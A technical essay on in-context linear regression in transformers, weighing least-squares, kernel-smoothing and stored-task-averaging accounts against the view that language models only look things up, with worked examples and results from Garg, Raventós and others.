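# Does near-optimal in-context regression count against the view that language models only look things up?

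## What are in-context regression and lookup-based accounts of language models?

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word. When a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, the model will often complete the last one correctly. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a translation prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien". The model continues with "dog". In this process, called in-context learning, the examples in the prompt improve the model's predictions without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

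The French example reveals little about how the model translates. Word pairs like these are common on the web, so the model may use the examples only to identify the task as translation, then recall "dog" from memory. Garg and colleagues ask whether models can learn new tasks from examples or are "simply indexing into a vast set of known tasks".

In-context regression is a controlled version of the same situation, with numbers in place of words. The task is to fit a straight line, or its equivalent in many dimensions. The researchers generate all the training data, so they know what the network was trained on and what the best possible prediction is. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, come close to the standard statistical method on this test. Some people take that as evidence against the view that language models only look things up. Whether it is depends on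 how the training works, what the statistical methods compute, and what "looking things up" means.

### The prompt and the training

A regression prompt is a list of input–label pairs followed by one input without a label:

$$(x_1,\; y_1,\; x_2,\; y_2,\; \dots,\; x_n,\; y_n,\; x_{\text{query}})$$

Each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and each label $y_i$ is a single number. A hidden weight vector $w$ links them through $y_i = w^\top x_i$: multiply each entry of the input by the matching entry of $w$, then add up. In this literature the weight vector *is* the task. (It belongs to the problem and has nothing to do with the network's own weights.)

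For example, in two dimensions with $w = (2, -1)$, the prompt might give $(1,0)$ with label 2 and $(1,1)$ with label 1, followed by $(3,1)$ with no label. The prompt doesn't contain $w$, but the two examples determine it, so the correct label for $(3,1)$ is 5.

Garg and colleagues work in 20 dimensions and draw every entry of the inputs and of $w$ from a bell curve centred on zero. They train a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, starting from random weights, only on such prompts and never on text. For each prompt, a program draws a new $w$ and computes the labels. The network predicts each label from what precedes it in the prompt, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error. With 64 prompts per step and 500,000 steps, training uses 32 million draws of $w$.

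This task tests learning because every prompt uses a new $w$. If $w$ never changed, the network could store it and ignore the examples. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses that case as a control, since it requires no in-context learning. When $w$ changes each time, a stored value doesn't help with the next prompt, so training favours a general procedure for getting from the examples to the label. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because the network is trained to learn by working through many small learning problems.

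To test the network, the researchers draw new weight vectors and plot its squared error against the number of examples given. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the transformer's error curve is close to that of least squares and far below that of nearest-neighbour prediction.

### The methods it is compared with

Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the inputs in the prompt, and $y$ for the column of their labels. Least squares fits a weight vector to the prompt and applies it to the query:

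$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2, \qquad \hat y = \hat w^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

Least squares chooses the linear rule with the smallest total squared error on the given labels. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many rules fit perfectly, and the convention is to take the one with the shortest $\hat w$. With at least $d$ examples and no noise in the labels, least squares recovers $w$ exactly.

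Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The penalty pulls the fitted rule towards zero, which limits the effect of noisy labels. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, ridge regression becomes least squares.

The k-nearest-neighbour method fits no rule. It finds the $k$ prompt examples whose inputs lie closest to the query, a set $N_k$, and averages their labels:

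$$\hat y = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k} y_i$$

Akyürek and colleagues use three neighbours, in one version with equal weights and in another with more weight on the closer ones. Kernel smoothing carries the second idea through the whole prompt. Every label counts, in proportion to a similarity score $K$ between its input and the query:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i y_i \, K(x_{\text{query}}, x_i)}{\sum_i K(x_{\text{query}}, x_i)}$$

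As long as the similarity scores are not negative, the result is a weighted average of the labels, so it must lie between the smallest and largest label. In the two-dimensional example above, the labels are 2 and 1 and the right answer is 5, so no choice of neighbours or non-negative similarity score can produce it.

Regression, like smoothing, combines stored labels. The ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the $y_i$, with weights $x_{\text{query}}^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x_i$. For the example above, least squares gives the labels weights of 2 and 1, and $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$. Those weights add up to 3, and in other cases some weights are negative, so the two methods differ in the restriction on the weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, explains that a linear model can either keep its fitted parameters and forget the examples, or keep all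 the examples and compare each new input with them. Both approaches give the same predictions, so we can't tell from a prediction alone what the system stored.

### Why the best method depends on the tasks

The last yardstick is the Bayes-optimal predictor:

$$\hat y = \mathbb{E}\left[\, y \mid x_{\text{query}},\, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n \right]$$

The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. No method has a lower average squared error. Computing this prediction requires specifying how the tasks, inputs and noise are generated, because that determines the probabilities.

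Suppose the entries of $w$ are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Akyürek and colleagues explain that the Bayes-optimal predictor is then ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression becomes least squares, so least squares is the right benchmark for Garg and colleagues' noise-free prompts.

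Now change one thing. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, draw a fixed pool of $T$ weight vectors before training and build every training prompt from one of them. For that distribution the best predictor is stored-task averaging:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-E_t/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(t)}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-E_t/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - w^{(t)\top} x_i\right)^2$$

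Here $E_t$ measures how badly the stored task $w^{(t)}$ fits the prompt, and badly fitting tasks get almost no weight. (The papers call this predictor dMMSE, or the memorizing solution.)

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two predictions can differ. The prompt has a single example, input 1 with label 2.2, the noise variance is 0.25, and the query is 2. If the only possible tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, and they are equally common, their weights after the prompt are about 0.17 and 0.83. The weighted average is 2.66, so the best prediction is 5.33. If $w$ instead comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, ridge regression gives $\hat w = 1.76$ and a best prediction of 3.52. Each prediction is optimal for its own distribution of tasks, even though the prompt is the same.

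Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that when a network is trained on a finite pool of tasks, there are always two optimal predictors, one for the tasks in the pool and one for the wider distribution they came from. The first minimises the training loss, so a network that handles new tasks well has not fully minimised it. A claim that a network is "near-optimal" therefore needs to specify a distribution of tasks.

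### Three things that "looking up" can mean

Sceptics about language models make at least three different claims under this heading, and the claims differ in what the model stores and where. Suppose a prompt lists used cars with their mileage and price, and ends with one more car whose price the model must predict. (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, gave language models prompts much like this.)

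In the first account, prompt lookup, the stored material is the prompt itself. The model finds the listed cars most like the last one and copies or averages their prices. Its weights supply only a measure of similarity and a copying operation. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* that language models do roughly this, with the smoothing formula given above. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic describe a possible mechanism, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to produce what came after it. They suggest that a "fuzzy" version, which also matches similar items, accounts for most in-context learning in large models, though they call their evidence preliminary and indirect.

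In task lookup, the network's weights store tasks, such as a rule for pricing used cars, and the examples in the prompt only identify which one to apply. Raventós and colleagues describe an earlier theory of this type, in which models "retrieve" relevant training tasks when given examples. Stored-task averaging is the exact counterpart of that theory for regression. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls task lookup "task recognition", distinguishes it from learning a new input–label rule, and reports that language models do both.

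On the corpus retrieval account, a model's weights hold a blurred record of its training text, such as advertisements, price guides and forum posts about cars. The model's answer is an approximate recollection of such passages, or something in between them. Kambhampati (2024) takes this view in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describing what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". They reconstruct text word by word and, unlike a database query, do not guarantee an exact copy of anything. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from the same research group, applies the claim to "standard" language models and treats OpenAI's o1, which produces a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, as a different kind of system.

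Some views fit more than one of these categories. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet compares a language model to a database that can interpolate between its entries. He adds that the entries are perhaps mainly programs, which a user fetches with a prompt. Fetching a program is task lookup, while fetching a fact is corpus retrieval.

An experiment could also refute prompt lookup without refuting task lookup, because a network that averages over stored tasks is not averaging labels from the prompt. Either claim counts against genuine in-context learning only if it is meant as a full explanation. Nafar and colleagues hold that models mix stored knowledge with learning from the examples, in proportions that depend on the prompt, and someone who believes in genuine in-context learning can accept that.

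"Retrieval" can also be defined so broadly that no experiment of this kind could count against it. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) argues that any model trained in the usual way is approximately equivalent to one that stores training examples and matches new inputs against them. If so, this is also true of a transformer that carries out a perfect regression on every prompt, with whole training prompts as the stored examples. Regression results can therefore bear on corpus retrieval only if it is defined more narrowly than this.

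### From an error curve to language models

The argument from in-context regression against lookup has four steps:

1. The trained transformer's error curve matches that of least squares.
2. Therefore the network computes a regression from the examples in the prompt.
3. Therefore transformers do more than look things up.
4. Therefore language models, which are transformers, do more than look things up.

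Garg and colleagues take their error curves to indicate that the network "encodes a more complex algorithm" than simple methods such as nearest neighbours. In its discussion of earlier work, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) cites the regression experiments as support, "to some degree", for the broader idea that language models can learn input–label rules from examples. The claim about the network's algorithm needs evidence beyond the error curves, and the claim about language models needs further evidence still.

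When a network's squared-error curve closely matches the optimal method's, its predictions must also be close to the optimal ones, on average, for prompts like those in the test. This is because a predictor's average squared error equals the lowest possible error plus its average squared distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction. The curve doesn't show how the network arrives at its predictions or what it would predict for other prompts. Akyürek and colleagues say explicitly that their main measure of agreement compares outputs "regardless of the algorithm", and they examine the network's internal states for evidence about the computation.

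If the network does compute a regression, that would show only that a transformer can do so after training on 32 million problems designed for the purpose, not that transformers in general do. The evidence would also need to rule out that the network is computing a very good average over tasks from training. Comparisons with nearest-neighbour baselines can't rule this out, because those baselines use only the prompt.

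Language models train on ordinary text rather than on sequences that each use a fresh weight vector, and they read numbers as pieces of text rather than as the vectors that Garg and colleagues feed to their network. They might still learn a similar procedure from tables, worked examples and other patterned text, but finding out requires testing them. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models from the Qwen-3 family, comparing their errors on numerical functions with those of a near-ideal statistical method and of a single nearest neighbour.

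## Which lookup methods does a least-squares error curve rule out?

The argument against lookup starts from a plot by Garg and colleagues. They trained a 12-layer network with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They began with short prompts that used only 5 of the 20 dimensions and worked up to prompts of 41 examples that used all 20. They then tested the network on 1,280 new prompts and plotted its squared error, divided by 20, against the number of examples.

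Errors are divided by 20, the average squared label in these prompts, so a method that always answers zero has an error of 1. The plot compares the transformer with least squares, nearest-neighbour averaging, and a shortcut that estimates $w$ by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the products. With 20 examples, least squares has an error of exactly 0 and the transformer has an error of 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error falls to 0.0006. The transformer never quite matches least squares, but the two simpler methods have much larger errors than either.

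### The shape of the least-squares curve

When a prompt has fewer examples than dimensions, it can't determine $w$. Each label gives the inner product of $w$ with one input. Together the labels fix the part of $w$ that lies in the span of the inputs (the subspace that combinations of the inputs fill) and leave the rest open. As Nakkiran explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), smallest-norm least squares recovers exactly the part that the labels fix:

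$$\hat w = X^{+}y = X^{+}X\,w = Pw$$

Here $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that produces the smallest-norm fit, and $P$ projects a vector onto the span of the inputs. When the query has independent standard Gaussian entries, the expected squared error is the squared length of the missing part, $\lVert w - Pw \rVert^2$. A set of $k$ random inputs spans a $k$-dimensional subspace with a random orientation, which on average captures a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. That squared length averages $d$, so the normalised error is

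$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w - Pw\rVert^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{d}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)d \;=\; 1-\frac{k}{d}$$

In 20 dimensions, the curve falls in a straight line, from 0.75 at 5 examples to 0.5 at 10 and 0 at 20. No method has a lower average error than least squares on these prompts. The part of $w$ that the examples don't determine is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so zero is the best guess for it.

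If $w = (2,-1)$ again and the prompt contains only the input $(1,0)$, labelled 2, least squares fits $(2,0)$ and predicts 6 for the query $(3,1)$. The right answer is 5, and the whole error comes from the second coordinate, which the prompt gives no information about. If the prompt also contains $(0,1)$, labelled $-1$, the fit becomes $(2,-1)$ and the prediction is 5.

If the input $(1,0)$ has label 2 and $(0,1)$ has label $-1$, least squares predicts the label of $(3,1)$ by multiplying the first label by 3 and the second by 1, which gives $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$. Copying the label of the nearest neighbour, $(1,0)$, gives 2. Averaging the labels can't give 5 either, since every average of 2 and $-1$ lies between them.

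### Least squares also combines stored labels

As the previous section noted, a least-squares prediction is itself a weighted sum of the prompt labels. The dual form of ridge regression, an equivalent way of writing it, shows where the weights come from:

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, y_i, \qquad a = (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} X x_{\text{query}}$$

It follows from the earlier formula through the identity $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The vector $X x_{\text{query}}$ lists the inner product of the query with each example input, which serves as a similarity score. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner products between examples, and multiplying by $(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$ corrects the scores for overlap between examples.

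In the example above, the two inputs are at right angles and have length 1, so $XX^\top$ is the identity matrix. With no penalty, the weights are the similarity scores, 3 and 1. In the previous section's example, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ overlap. Their raw scores with the query $(3,1)$ are 3 and 4, and using these as weights gives $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$, twice the right answer. The correction changes the weights to 2 and 1, which gives 5.

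The shortcut baseline uses this formula without the correction, weighting each label by its raw score divided by $k$. For Gaussian inputs, its expected normalised error works out to $(d+1)/k$, or about 0.53 with 40 examples in 20 dimensions. Like least squares, it can give a label a negative weight, so negative weights alone aren't enough to reach an error of 0.0006.

The claim that the transformer "interpolates between the examples" may mean only that its answer is a weighted sum of their labels. Least squares also gives a weighted sum of the labels, so a least-squares error curve can't count against that claim. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, write both linear regression and kernel smoothing as $\sum_i K(x_{\text{query}}, x_i)\,y_i$, with only the choice of $K$ differing. The curve can rule out prompt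 lookup only if "lookup" means a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

### Why nearest neighbours are a weak rival

Even in the narrower sense, the plot tests lookup less severely than it appears to, because nearest-neighbour prediction works badly on random points in 20 dimensions. On noise-free prompts, a weighted average of labels equals the label of a weighted average of inputs:

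$$\sum_i a_i y_i = w^\top p, \qquad p = \sum_i a_i x_i$$

A lookup method therefore answers as though the query were at $p$. If the weights depend only on the inputs, the expected normalised error over random $w$ is $\lVert x_{\text{query}} - p\rVert^2/d$, where $d$ is the dimension.

A method that copies the label of a randomly chosen example has an error of 2, twice the error of always answering zero, because two independent Gaussian inputs are on average a squared distance of $2d$ apart. Averaging all $k$ labels in the prompt gives an error of $1 + 1/k$, which is also worse than answering zero. Copying a single label beats answering zero only when the example is closer to the query than the origin is. In 20 dimensions, a random example meets that condition about 2% of the time, so even a prompt with 40 examples contains fewer than one on average.

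Averaging the labels of several neighbours helps somewhat, but the stand-in $p$ must still lie in the convex hull of the inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the query is outside the hull, no non-negative weights that sum to one give the right label for every $w$. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point almost never falls in the hull when there are fewer points than dimensions. Adding examples helps very slowly. The hull of forty random inputs in 20 dimensions contains the origin only half the time, and it is less likely to contain a typical query, which is about 4.4 units from the origin.

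In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured the effect on image data. After reducing each image to 20 numbers with a random projection, they found that 50,000 training images of handwritten digits enclosed only 12% of the test images. For the ImageNet photograph collection, about a million training images enclosed 48%.

If interpolation means staying inside the hull, the transformer extrapolates on nearly every regression prompt. But Balestriero and colleagues argue that successful image classifiers also extrapolate in this sense, and that whether a system interpolates or extrapolates is a poor guide to how well it handles new cases.

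### A fairer lookup baseline

A stronger rival would be kernel smoothing with a learned distance:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i y_i \exp\left(-(x_{\text{query}}-x_i)^\top M (x_{\text{query}}-x_i)\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(-(x_{\text{query}}-x_i)^\top M (x_{\text{query}}-x_i)\right)}$$

Training sets the matrix $M$, which determines how much each direction counts and how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A transformer can easily compute a smoother of this form because its attention layers already take weighted averages over earlier positions, using a step called softmax to make the weights positive and sum to one. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that a single softmax attention block can represent such a smoother.

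Training can also find such solutions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) prove in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that gradient descent can train a single softmax attention layer to behave like a classifier that copies the nearest example's label. In the setting of *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024), training reduces to learning the width of the kernel. If every training function is constant, the best width is infinite and the layer weights all the labels equally. Shen and colleagues trained transformers on nonlinear functions that depend on only a few directions of the input. The attention scores in the final layer correlated strongly with the ideal kernel, which measures distance only along those directions.

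Transformers can therefore learn lookup when the training tasks reward it. Garg and colleagues don't test whether a well-tuned smoother could match the error curve in 20-dimensional linear regression, but the geometry gives a lower limit on the smoother's error.

The query lies about 4.4 units from the origin. Along the direction from the origin to the query, each example's position is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 40 such draws averages about 2.2. Any weighted average of the inputs therefore falls short of the query by about 2.2 units or more. Squaring the shortfall, allowing for its variation between prompts and dividing by 20 gives a normalised error of at least 0.29, roughly 500 times the transformer's 0.0006. With 20 examples, the minimum error is about 0.36, and the transformer's error is 0.02. These minimums apply to every similarity measure computed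 from the inputs alone, including the best learned one. Shrinking the answer towards zero doesn't bring the error below them, because it moves the weighted average back towards the origin.

This result is much firmer than the comparison with nearest neighbours, and it comes from the part of the curve with 20 or more examples. With 10 examples, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.46, which is below the least-squares error of 0.5, so it rules nothing out.

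The limit also assumes that the weights don't depend on the labels. Without that assumption, the only restriction is that the method's answer lies between the smallest and largest labels, and with 40 examples the true answer falls outside that range in just 2 prompts out of 41. In a transformer with several layers, the labels can influence the later averaging steps. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) accepts that a single attention layer can be seen as kernel smoothing, but argues that this view is limited because stacked layers can change the target values between steps. Repeatedly smoothing the remaining error is one way to carry out regression, so the curve rules out a single round of lookup and averaging but not a regression built from many such rounds.

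### Prompts unlike the training prompts

Error curves on ordinary prompts average over many queries. Another way to separate regression from smoothing is to keep the examples fixed and move the query. As the query moves away from the examples, a smoother's output levels off near the label of the outermost example, a nearest-neighbour method's output changes in steps, and the output of least squares continues in a straight line.

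Garg and colleagues moved the query along random directions and found that the transformer's predictions followed the correct line, or its projection when the prompt had fewer than 20 examples. Doubling the size of the query raised the error only a little, and the error grew slowly beyond that. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses the same approach with a single input variable, plotting a small transformer's outputs at 100 query points for one set of examples, and they lie on the least-squares line. That network uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax, so it isn't restricted to averaging. Garg and colleagues' result, which comes from a full transformer, is therefore better evidence against smoothing.

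Garg and colleagues also tested the trained network on several kinds of prompt that it hadn't met in training. Least squares has zero error in every case in this table:

| Change to the prompt | Transformer's error, 20 examples | Transformer's error, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Examples all in one orthant, query elsewhere | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| All inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
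| Query identical to one of the examples | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

An orthant is a region in which every coordinate keeps the same sign, like a quadrant in two dimensions. There are about a million orthants in 20 dimensions, so when all the examples come from one, a random query almost never lands in it. Garg and colleagues take the network's low error on these prompts as evidence that it isn't using a variant of nearest-neighbour search. That inference holds, but ordinary queries already lie outside the convex hull of the examples, so the test changes the situation for a smoother less than it seems to. The test is more useful against the uncorrected shortcut, because inputs from a single orthant overlap heavily and a method that doesn't correct for overlap makes large errors on them. The network's error did rise, to three times its usual value with 20 examples and nearly seven times with 40.

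The subspace test also concerns the correction. With more than 10 examples in a 10-dimensional subspace, some inputs are linear combinations of others, so the network has to avoid counting the same information twice. Its low error suggests that it does. In the full 20-dimensional training prompts, such combinations appear only after the twentieth example. The short prompts used early in training also contained them, but always in a fixed set of coordinates rather than a random subspace.

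When the query repeats an example, the nearest-neighbour method is exactly right, so good performance there can't separate lookup from regression. A query at right angles to every example is a more useful test. The prompt has no information about the answer, so the best prediction is zero, which gives a normalised error of 1. The network's error was close to 1. A smoother would return a weighted average of the labels, which would raise the error by the normalised squared length of the same weighted average of the example inputs. Copying one label would give an error of about 2. Together, the two tests show that the network reproduces a known label when the query repeats an example and disregards the labels when none is relevant.

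The network did less well when the researchers drew inputs whose variance fell off as $1/i^2$ from the first direction to the twentieth. It matched least squares up to 10 examples, and then its error stopped falling. In most cases the error was still less than half that of the nearest-neighbour baseline. An exact least-squares procedure would have reached zero error at 20 examples, so the network can't be running one on these prompts.

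Rescaling gave a similar result. With 40 examples, least squares stays exact when every weight vector or every input is multiplied by a constant. When the researchers multiplied the weights by 1/3, 1/2, 2 and 3, the network's errors were 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016 and 0.0278. Multiplying the inputs by the same factors gave errors of 0.30, 0.013, 0.043 and 0.58. The network's procedure works well only near the scale of the training inputs. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) reports such boundaries for all the small transformers trained in the study.

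The noise test is perhaps the most informative, because in it the network makes the same mistake as least squares. Garg and colleagues added Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the labels, though the network had trained only on noise-free prompts. For least squares, Nakkiran gives an approximate formula for the error with fewer examples than dimensions. In the normalised units used here, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, it reads

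$$\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{d}\cdot\frac{k}{d-k}$$

The first term is the line derived above. The second grows sharply as $k$ approaches $d$. With as many examples as dimensions, only one weight vector fits all the labels exactly, and it must be very long to fit the noise too. In 20 dimensions, the formula gives an error of 0.40 with 15 examples and 0.55 with 18, so adding three examples makes the prediction worse. The error falls again once there are more examples than dimensions, a pattern known as double descent.

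The transformer's error curve has the same bump. It follows least squares closely except when the number of examples is near 20. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty would do better throughout, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows for large problems. None of the network's training prompts contained noise, so nothing in training would have taught it the penalty. A method that merely happened to have low error could have avoided the bump, and nothing about a smoother would make its error rise exactly where the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. The shared bump is therefore better evidence of a regression-like computation than the low error is.

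### Other kinds of function

The same researchers trained separate transformers on three other classes of function, also with 20-dimensional inputs. They chose classes for which the standard method takes more work than solving a linear system.

One experiment used weight vectors with only 3 non-zero entries, in positions that changed from prompt to prompt. The usual method for such problems is Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty favours solutions with many zeros. Lasso had errors of 0.62 with 5 examples and 0.08 with 10, and a transformer trained on these problems had 0.58 and 0.09. By the formula $1 - k/d$, ordinary least squares would have errors of 0.75 and 0.5. The transformer therefore uses the sparsity, so its match with least squares in the main experiment depends on the training prompts.

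The second class consists of decision trees. Each tree checks the sign of one coordinate at each of four steps, then returns the value stored at one of its 16 endpoints, or leaves. With 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.80 for a standard tree-building method and 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees. When the two methods were given only the signs of the coordinates, which are all the trees depend on, their errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31.

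These results count less against prompt lookup than the linear ones do. All inputs that reach the same leaf have the same label, and with 100 examples nearly every leaf contains at least one, so copying the label of an example from the right leaf would give the exact answer. A fixed learned distance can't identify the right leaf, because the relevant coordinates change from prompt to prompt. But the error curve doesn't rule out that the network infers from the prompt which coordinates matter and then looks up a matching example.

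The third class is small neural networks with 100 hidden units. With 100 examples, the transformer had an error of 0.17, the same as a new network of that design trained on those examples. Garg and colleagues then gave the transformer linear prompts, which they hadn't explicitly trained it on. With 20, 50 and 100 examples its errors were 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01, close to the 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003 of a small network trained on each prompt. Least squares is exact in all three cases. Two transformers of the same design therefore have different error curves on linear prompts, one close to least squares and the other close to a trained neural network, depending on the functions they were trained on.

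### Could the network have stored the answers?

The methods so far look things up in the prompt, but the network might also look up training material stored in its weights. Garg and colleagues consider two possibilities. The first is that the network recalls a similar training prompt. They reply that the inputs of a 40-example prompt contain 800 numbers, so a test prompt has a negligible chance of closely resembling any training prompt.

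The second possibility is that the transformer recalls a similar weight vector. The researchers drew 32 million random vectors, as many as the network meets in training, and for each new task found the one closest to the true $w$. Predicting with it gave an average error of 0.216, compared with 0.505 when only 10,000 vectors were stored. This test favors the lookup account, since a real method would have to find the closest vector from the examples alone. The transformer's error with 40 examples is below 0.001.

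Storing more vectors wouldn't close the gap. In $d$ dimensions the squared distance to the nearest of $N$ stored vectors shrinks roughly as $N^{-2/d}$, which is $N^{-1/10}$ here. Going from 10,000 to 32 million vectors should therefore reduce the error by a factor of about 2.2, and the measured reduction is 2.3. Halving the error again would take about a thousand times as many vectors. Reducing it from 0.216 to 0.001 would take around $10^{23}$ times as many.

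In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network on prompts built from a fixed set of 10,000 weight vectors, with new inputs each time. Its error on new tasks was close to the original network's. The best single vector from such a set has an error of about 0.5, so the network can't be picking one and applying it. Training on a million distinct prompts, repeated as needed, was also nearly as good as training on 32 million.

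These results rule out recall of one stored prompt or one stored vector, but not a combination of several. In two dimensions, neither $(1,0)$ nor $(0,1)$ is close to $w = (2,-1)$, yet twice the first minus the second equals $w$. Likewise, 20 linearly independent stored vectors can be combined to produce any $w$ in 20 dimensions. However, if the network could use any coefficients, finding the right ones from the prompt would itself be a regression problem, so storage of that kind doesn't support the view that the network only looks things up.

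Combining stored prompts can also work when no stored prompt is similar to the new one. Turnbull and Simon train a kernel regression on the same kind of task, using the dual formula with whole training prompts in place of single inputs. The method compares a new prompt with every stored prompt and returns a weighted sum of the stored answers. The comparison formula stays fixed during training. In a problem with 5 dimensions, 7 examples per prompt and only 16 training tasks, the method's error on new tasks approached that of ridge regression, then rose as the number of training prompts grew further. So if test prompts look nothing like training prompts, a model can't be recalling a near-copy, but it could still be computing a weighted combination of many dissimilar ones.

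This argument doesn't rule out stored-task averaging either. The average can be much closer to the true $w$ than any single stored task is, so the figures of 0.216 and 0.505 don't limit its error. Testing for it requires varying the number of training tasks and comparing the network's predictions with the average's predictions, as Raventós and colleagues did.

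## Could the transformer be averaging over tasks stored in training?

The evidence so far does not rule out stored-task averaging. This averaging is the strongest version of task lookup because no predictor has a lower average error on prompts built from the stored tasks.

### How stored-task averaging works

For a pool of $T$ tasks, the earlier formula can take another form, in which a softmax gives each stored vector its share $p_t$:

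$$\hat w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, w^{(t)}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(w^{(t)\top}X^\top y - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^{(t)\top}X^\top X\, w^{(t)}\right)$$

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The score comes from expanding the squared error $E_t$ and dropping the term $y^\top y$, which is the same for every task. The first part of the score is large when a stored vector lines up with $X^\top y$, the sum of the prompt's inputs, each multiplied by its label. The second part lowers the score of tasks that predict large labels for these inputs. A network could therefore run the method with two summaries of the prompt, $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X$, and a store of tasks.

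Ridge regression computes the same kind of average, but over every possible weight vector, with each vector counted in proportion to its Gaussian probability. The two methods differ only in which tasks they average over.

Take the earlier one-dimensional example again, with stored slopes 1 and 3, a noise variance of 0.25, and the same ridge regression as before. Every example has input 1, and the noise in these particular labels happens to be zero. The estimates of the slope are:

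| True slope | Examples | Stored-task averaging | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in the pool) | 1 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 3 (in the pool) | 4 | 3.00 | 2.82 |
| 5 (new) | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 (new) | 4 | 3.00 | 4.71 |

When the true slope is 5, the label differs from the prediction of stored slope 3 by 2 and from that of stored slope 1 by 4. The squared errors are 4 and 16, so slope 1 gets about $e^{-24}$ of the weight after one example and $e^{-96}$ after four. More examples move the estimate closer to 3, while ridge regression gives $5n/(n+0.25)$ after $n$ examples, which approaches 5.

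In higher dimensions the estimate always lies in the convex hull of the stored vectors, and with many examples it settles on the stored vector closest to the true one. The estimate can also be sensitive to noise when the true task lies between stored ones. Suppose the stored slopes are 1 and 3, the true slope is 2, and the model sees one example at x = 1. A noise-free label gives an estimate of exactly 2, but noise of 0.5, one standard deviation, puts 98% of the weight on slope 3 and moves the estimate to 2.96.

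A network that works this way should therefore beat ridge regression on old tasks and lose to it on new ones.

### Changing the number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues looked for this pattern in transformers trained on task pools of different sizes. They used 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew each pool from a standard Gaussian distribution and gave every training prompt new inputs and new noise, so tasks repeated but prompts did not.

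The main network had 8 layers and trained on 128 million prompts, in 500,000 steps of 256. Each task appeared in about 2 million prompts when the pool held 64 tasks, and in about 4,000 when it held 32,768. The researchers measured the network's error on new prompts from training tasks and on prompts from freshly drawn tasks. They also measured how far its individual predictions were from those of stored-task averaging and of ridge regression.

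When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network had nearly the same error as averaging over stored tasks. It was as accurate as possible on the tasks it was trained on and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. Judging by its behaviour, a transformer trained this way is a lookup system, even though it has the same design as networks that do regression.

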